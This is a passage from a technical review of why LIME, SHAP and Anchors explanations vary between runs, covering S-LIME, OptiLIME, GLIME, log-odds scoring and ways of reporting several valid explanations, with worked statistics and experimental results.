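Someone has to choose the penalties, though, and a different choice gives a different explanation. The method also accepts constraints that exclude particular words, so an auditor can check whether any valid explanation leaves out a person's name, for example. If none does, the prediction depends on the name. The experiments used fully connected and convolutional networks and texts of up to 100 words. Each explanation requires many separate proofs about the network.

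### Drawing more samples for LIME

LIME's main problem is noise, which a larger sample would reduce, but it is hard to know how large the sample should be. *S-LIME* addresses this for a version of LIME that selects features one at a time, each time choosing the feature most strongly correlated with what the fit doesn't yet account for. Before accepting a feature, S-LIME tests whether it would probably rank above the second-best feature again in a new sample of the same size.

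Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the two estimated correlations, and let $s^2$ be the variance of the difference between the two features' contributions in a single sample. S-LIME accepts the leader if

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}} ,$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error. The factor of 2 is there because the new sample would be as noisy as the present one. If the test fails, S-LIME uses the size of the observed lead to estimate how many samples it needs, then starts again with that number. A lead of one standard error (the square root in the formula) requires 2.7 times as many samples. A lead of a tenth of a standard error requires about 270 times as many, and for two equally important features no number is enough. S-LIME therefore needs an upper limit on the sample size.

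When one random forest prediction on breast cancer data with 30 features was explained twenty times, LIME's top feature had an average overlap of 0.61 between runs, and its top five had 0.59. S-LIME raised these to 1.00 and 0.85. The fifth place stayed uncertain because two features had almost the same influence. For a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 features, S-LIME raised the overlap of the top five from 0.26 to 1.00 for one patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for another.

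LIME had only 1,000 samples in these experiments, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the cancer data and 100,000 for sepsis. The results therefore show that larger samples improve stability, but not that S-LIME is more stable than LIME with an equally large fixed sample. S-LIME's test can still save computation on inputs that need fewer samples.

LIME may need many more samples than its default of 5,000 to give repeatable explanations. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) used LIME on a network that sorts cancer pathology reports of up to 3,000 words. With the default setting, the explanations changed from run to run. After rerunning LIME on hundreds of reports, they concluded that about 50,000 samples was close to the minimum for repeatable results. They don't give an overlap score, so it is unclear how repeatable these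 results were.

The larger sample raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes, or about 80 hours for 1,000 reports. If sampling noise follows the usual square-root rule, taking ten times as many samples reduces the noise only by a factor of about three. The researchers wanted to explain about 13,000 reports, which would have taken about six weeks. They switched to a gradient-based method, which took one or two seconds per report but needs access to the network's internals.

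### Changing where LIME samples

LIME's explanations also depend on the kernel width, which sets how quickly a sample's weight falls with its distance from the input. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) shows that this setting trades stability against fit. A wide kernel gives many samples substantial weight, which steadies the coefficients, but a straight line fits a curved function badly over a large region. A narrow kernel improves the fit but makes the coefficients less stable.

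OptiLIME searches for the widest kernel that gives the linear model a minimum $R^2$ chosen by the user. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the outputs that the linear model accounts for. Visani and colleagues used a target of 0.9 to explain predictions of mortality risk for two people in a health survey. One of them needed a narrower kernel, probably because the mortality model was more curved around that person, and this made the explanations less stable. The searches took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop.

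OptiLIME finds the most stable explanation available at a given fit, and the user can see when it still isn't stable enough. Accepting a lower fit improves stability, but the explanation then describes the model's average behaviour over a wider region instead of its behaviour near the input.

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) trace much of LIME's instability on images to samples that carry almost no weight. LIME divides an image into regions and removes about half of them in each sample. With the kernel they examine, a sample with even one region missing has a weight of $e^{-16}$, or about one ten-millionth. Almost all the samples then have a negligible effect, and the penalty on large coefficients dominates the fit. Visani and colleagues recommend dropping that penalty, but Tan and colleagues found that this alone helped only a little.

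GLIME instead builds the weights into the sampling, drawing nearby copies more often and counting every copy equally. One version, GLIME-Binomial, converges to the same explanation as LIME but needs far fewer samples. Over ten random seeds, the top 20 regions in LIME's explanations had an overlap of about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. Tan and colleagues report stable explanations from GLIME with 200 to 400 samples.

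Some of this improvement may not be real. By the paper's formula, GLIME-Binomial removes a region with probability $1/(1+e^{16})$, or about once in nine million draws. Nearly every sample would then be the unaltered image, so the fit could not distinguish the regions. If the software orders equal weights the same way each time, the overlap will be high even though the explanation contains no information. At a wider kernel, where a region is removed in 1.8% of draws, the overlap with 1,024 samples was 0.77 instead of 0.998. A different version, which adds random noise to the image instead of removing regions, reached 0.91 at both settings. That is better evidence of a real gain, but this version's explanations describe how the model responds to slight noise rather than to the removal of a region.

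Tan and colleagues also found GLIME-Binomial more stable than LIME on 100 IMDb reviews. But LIME's default weights for text fall slowly as words are removed, so the problem that GLIME solves should be much milder on text.

### Explaining log-odds instead of probabilities

Explaining the log-odds avoids the bend in the probability curve, which causes much of LIME's noise on confident predictions. In the twelve-word text, the log-odds are an exact linear function of which words are present, so LIME would give the five words weights very close to 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in every run. The words that tie as anchors would have a clear order that repeats from run to run. In the confident 60-word text, the 5% chance of a wrong order would almost disappear.

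The advantage is smaller for a neural network, whose log-odds aren't linear in the words either. SHAP would still vary with its background examples, and Anchors wouldn't change. Words that contribute equally to the log-odds remain tied.

Log-odds can also exaggerate differences that matter little in practice. A change in probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 is as large on this scale as one from 0.50 to 0.91, although only the second would matter to most decisions. Rounded probabilities can't be converted reliably either. A reported 1.00 gives infinite log-odds, and a reported 0.99 could correspond to log-odds anywhere from 4.2 to 5.3, so the raw score has to come directly from the model, as it does in the work of Chagas and colleagues. The repeated-run studies described so far don't compare the two scales on the same inputs, so the case for log-odds rests mainly on arithmetic.

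### Reporting more than one explanation

When a text contains redundant evidence, the most accurate answer may be that several explanations are valid. For the twelve-word text at $t=0.5$, the explanation could be that any one of five words is enough for a positive label. That explanation doesn't depend on which of the five words a run finds.

Repeated runs can supply such a list if the tie-breaking is random. If Anchors chose among the five words with equal probability, 21 runs would find all of them at least 95% of the time. These runs would take about twelve minutes at the 34 seconds per IMDB review that Lopardo and Garreau measured. The search in *What made you do this?* takes less computation, but it can miss sets that overlap. The list also needs a strict threshold, because at the default tolerance it would include the seven words that the classifier ignores.

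An alternative is to report how often each word or feature appears across runs. *S-LIME* reports these frequencies for LIME on the breast cancer data, with five features per explanation. Only three features appeared in all 100 runs, while the rest of the list varied considerably. A user who saw these frequencies would know which part of the list to rely on. But frequencies, like averages over runs, don't show which words belong together. They also depend on how the program searches, so a word that appears in 80% of runs isn't necessarily more important to the classifier than one that appears in 20%.

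Neither format works well for a very large tie. A list of 210 sets is too long to be useful, although "any four of these ten words" describes them all. A compact alternative is the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. At $t=0.5$ there is only one such set, the five weighted words together, so the explanation is stable and shows that the words are redundant. Finding it takes a lot of computation, since a hundred-word review has about 75 million sets of five words. This approach also works best when confidence is high. At $t=9.5$, where confidence is lower, the same text has six such sets.
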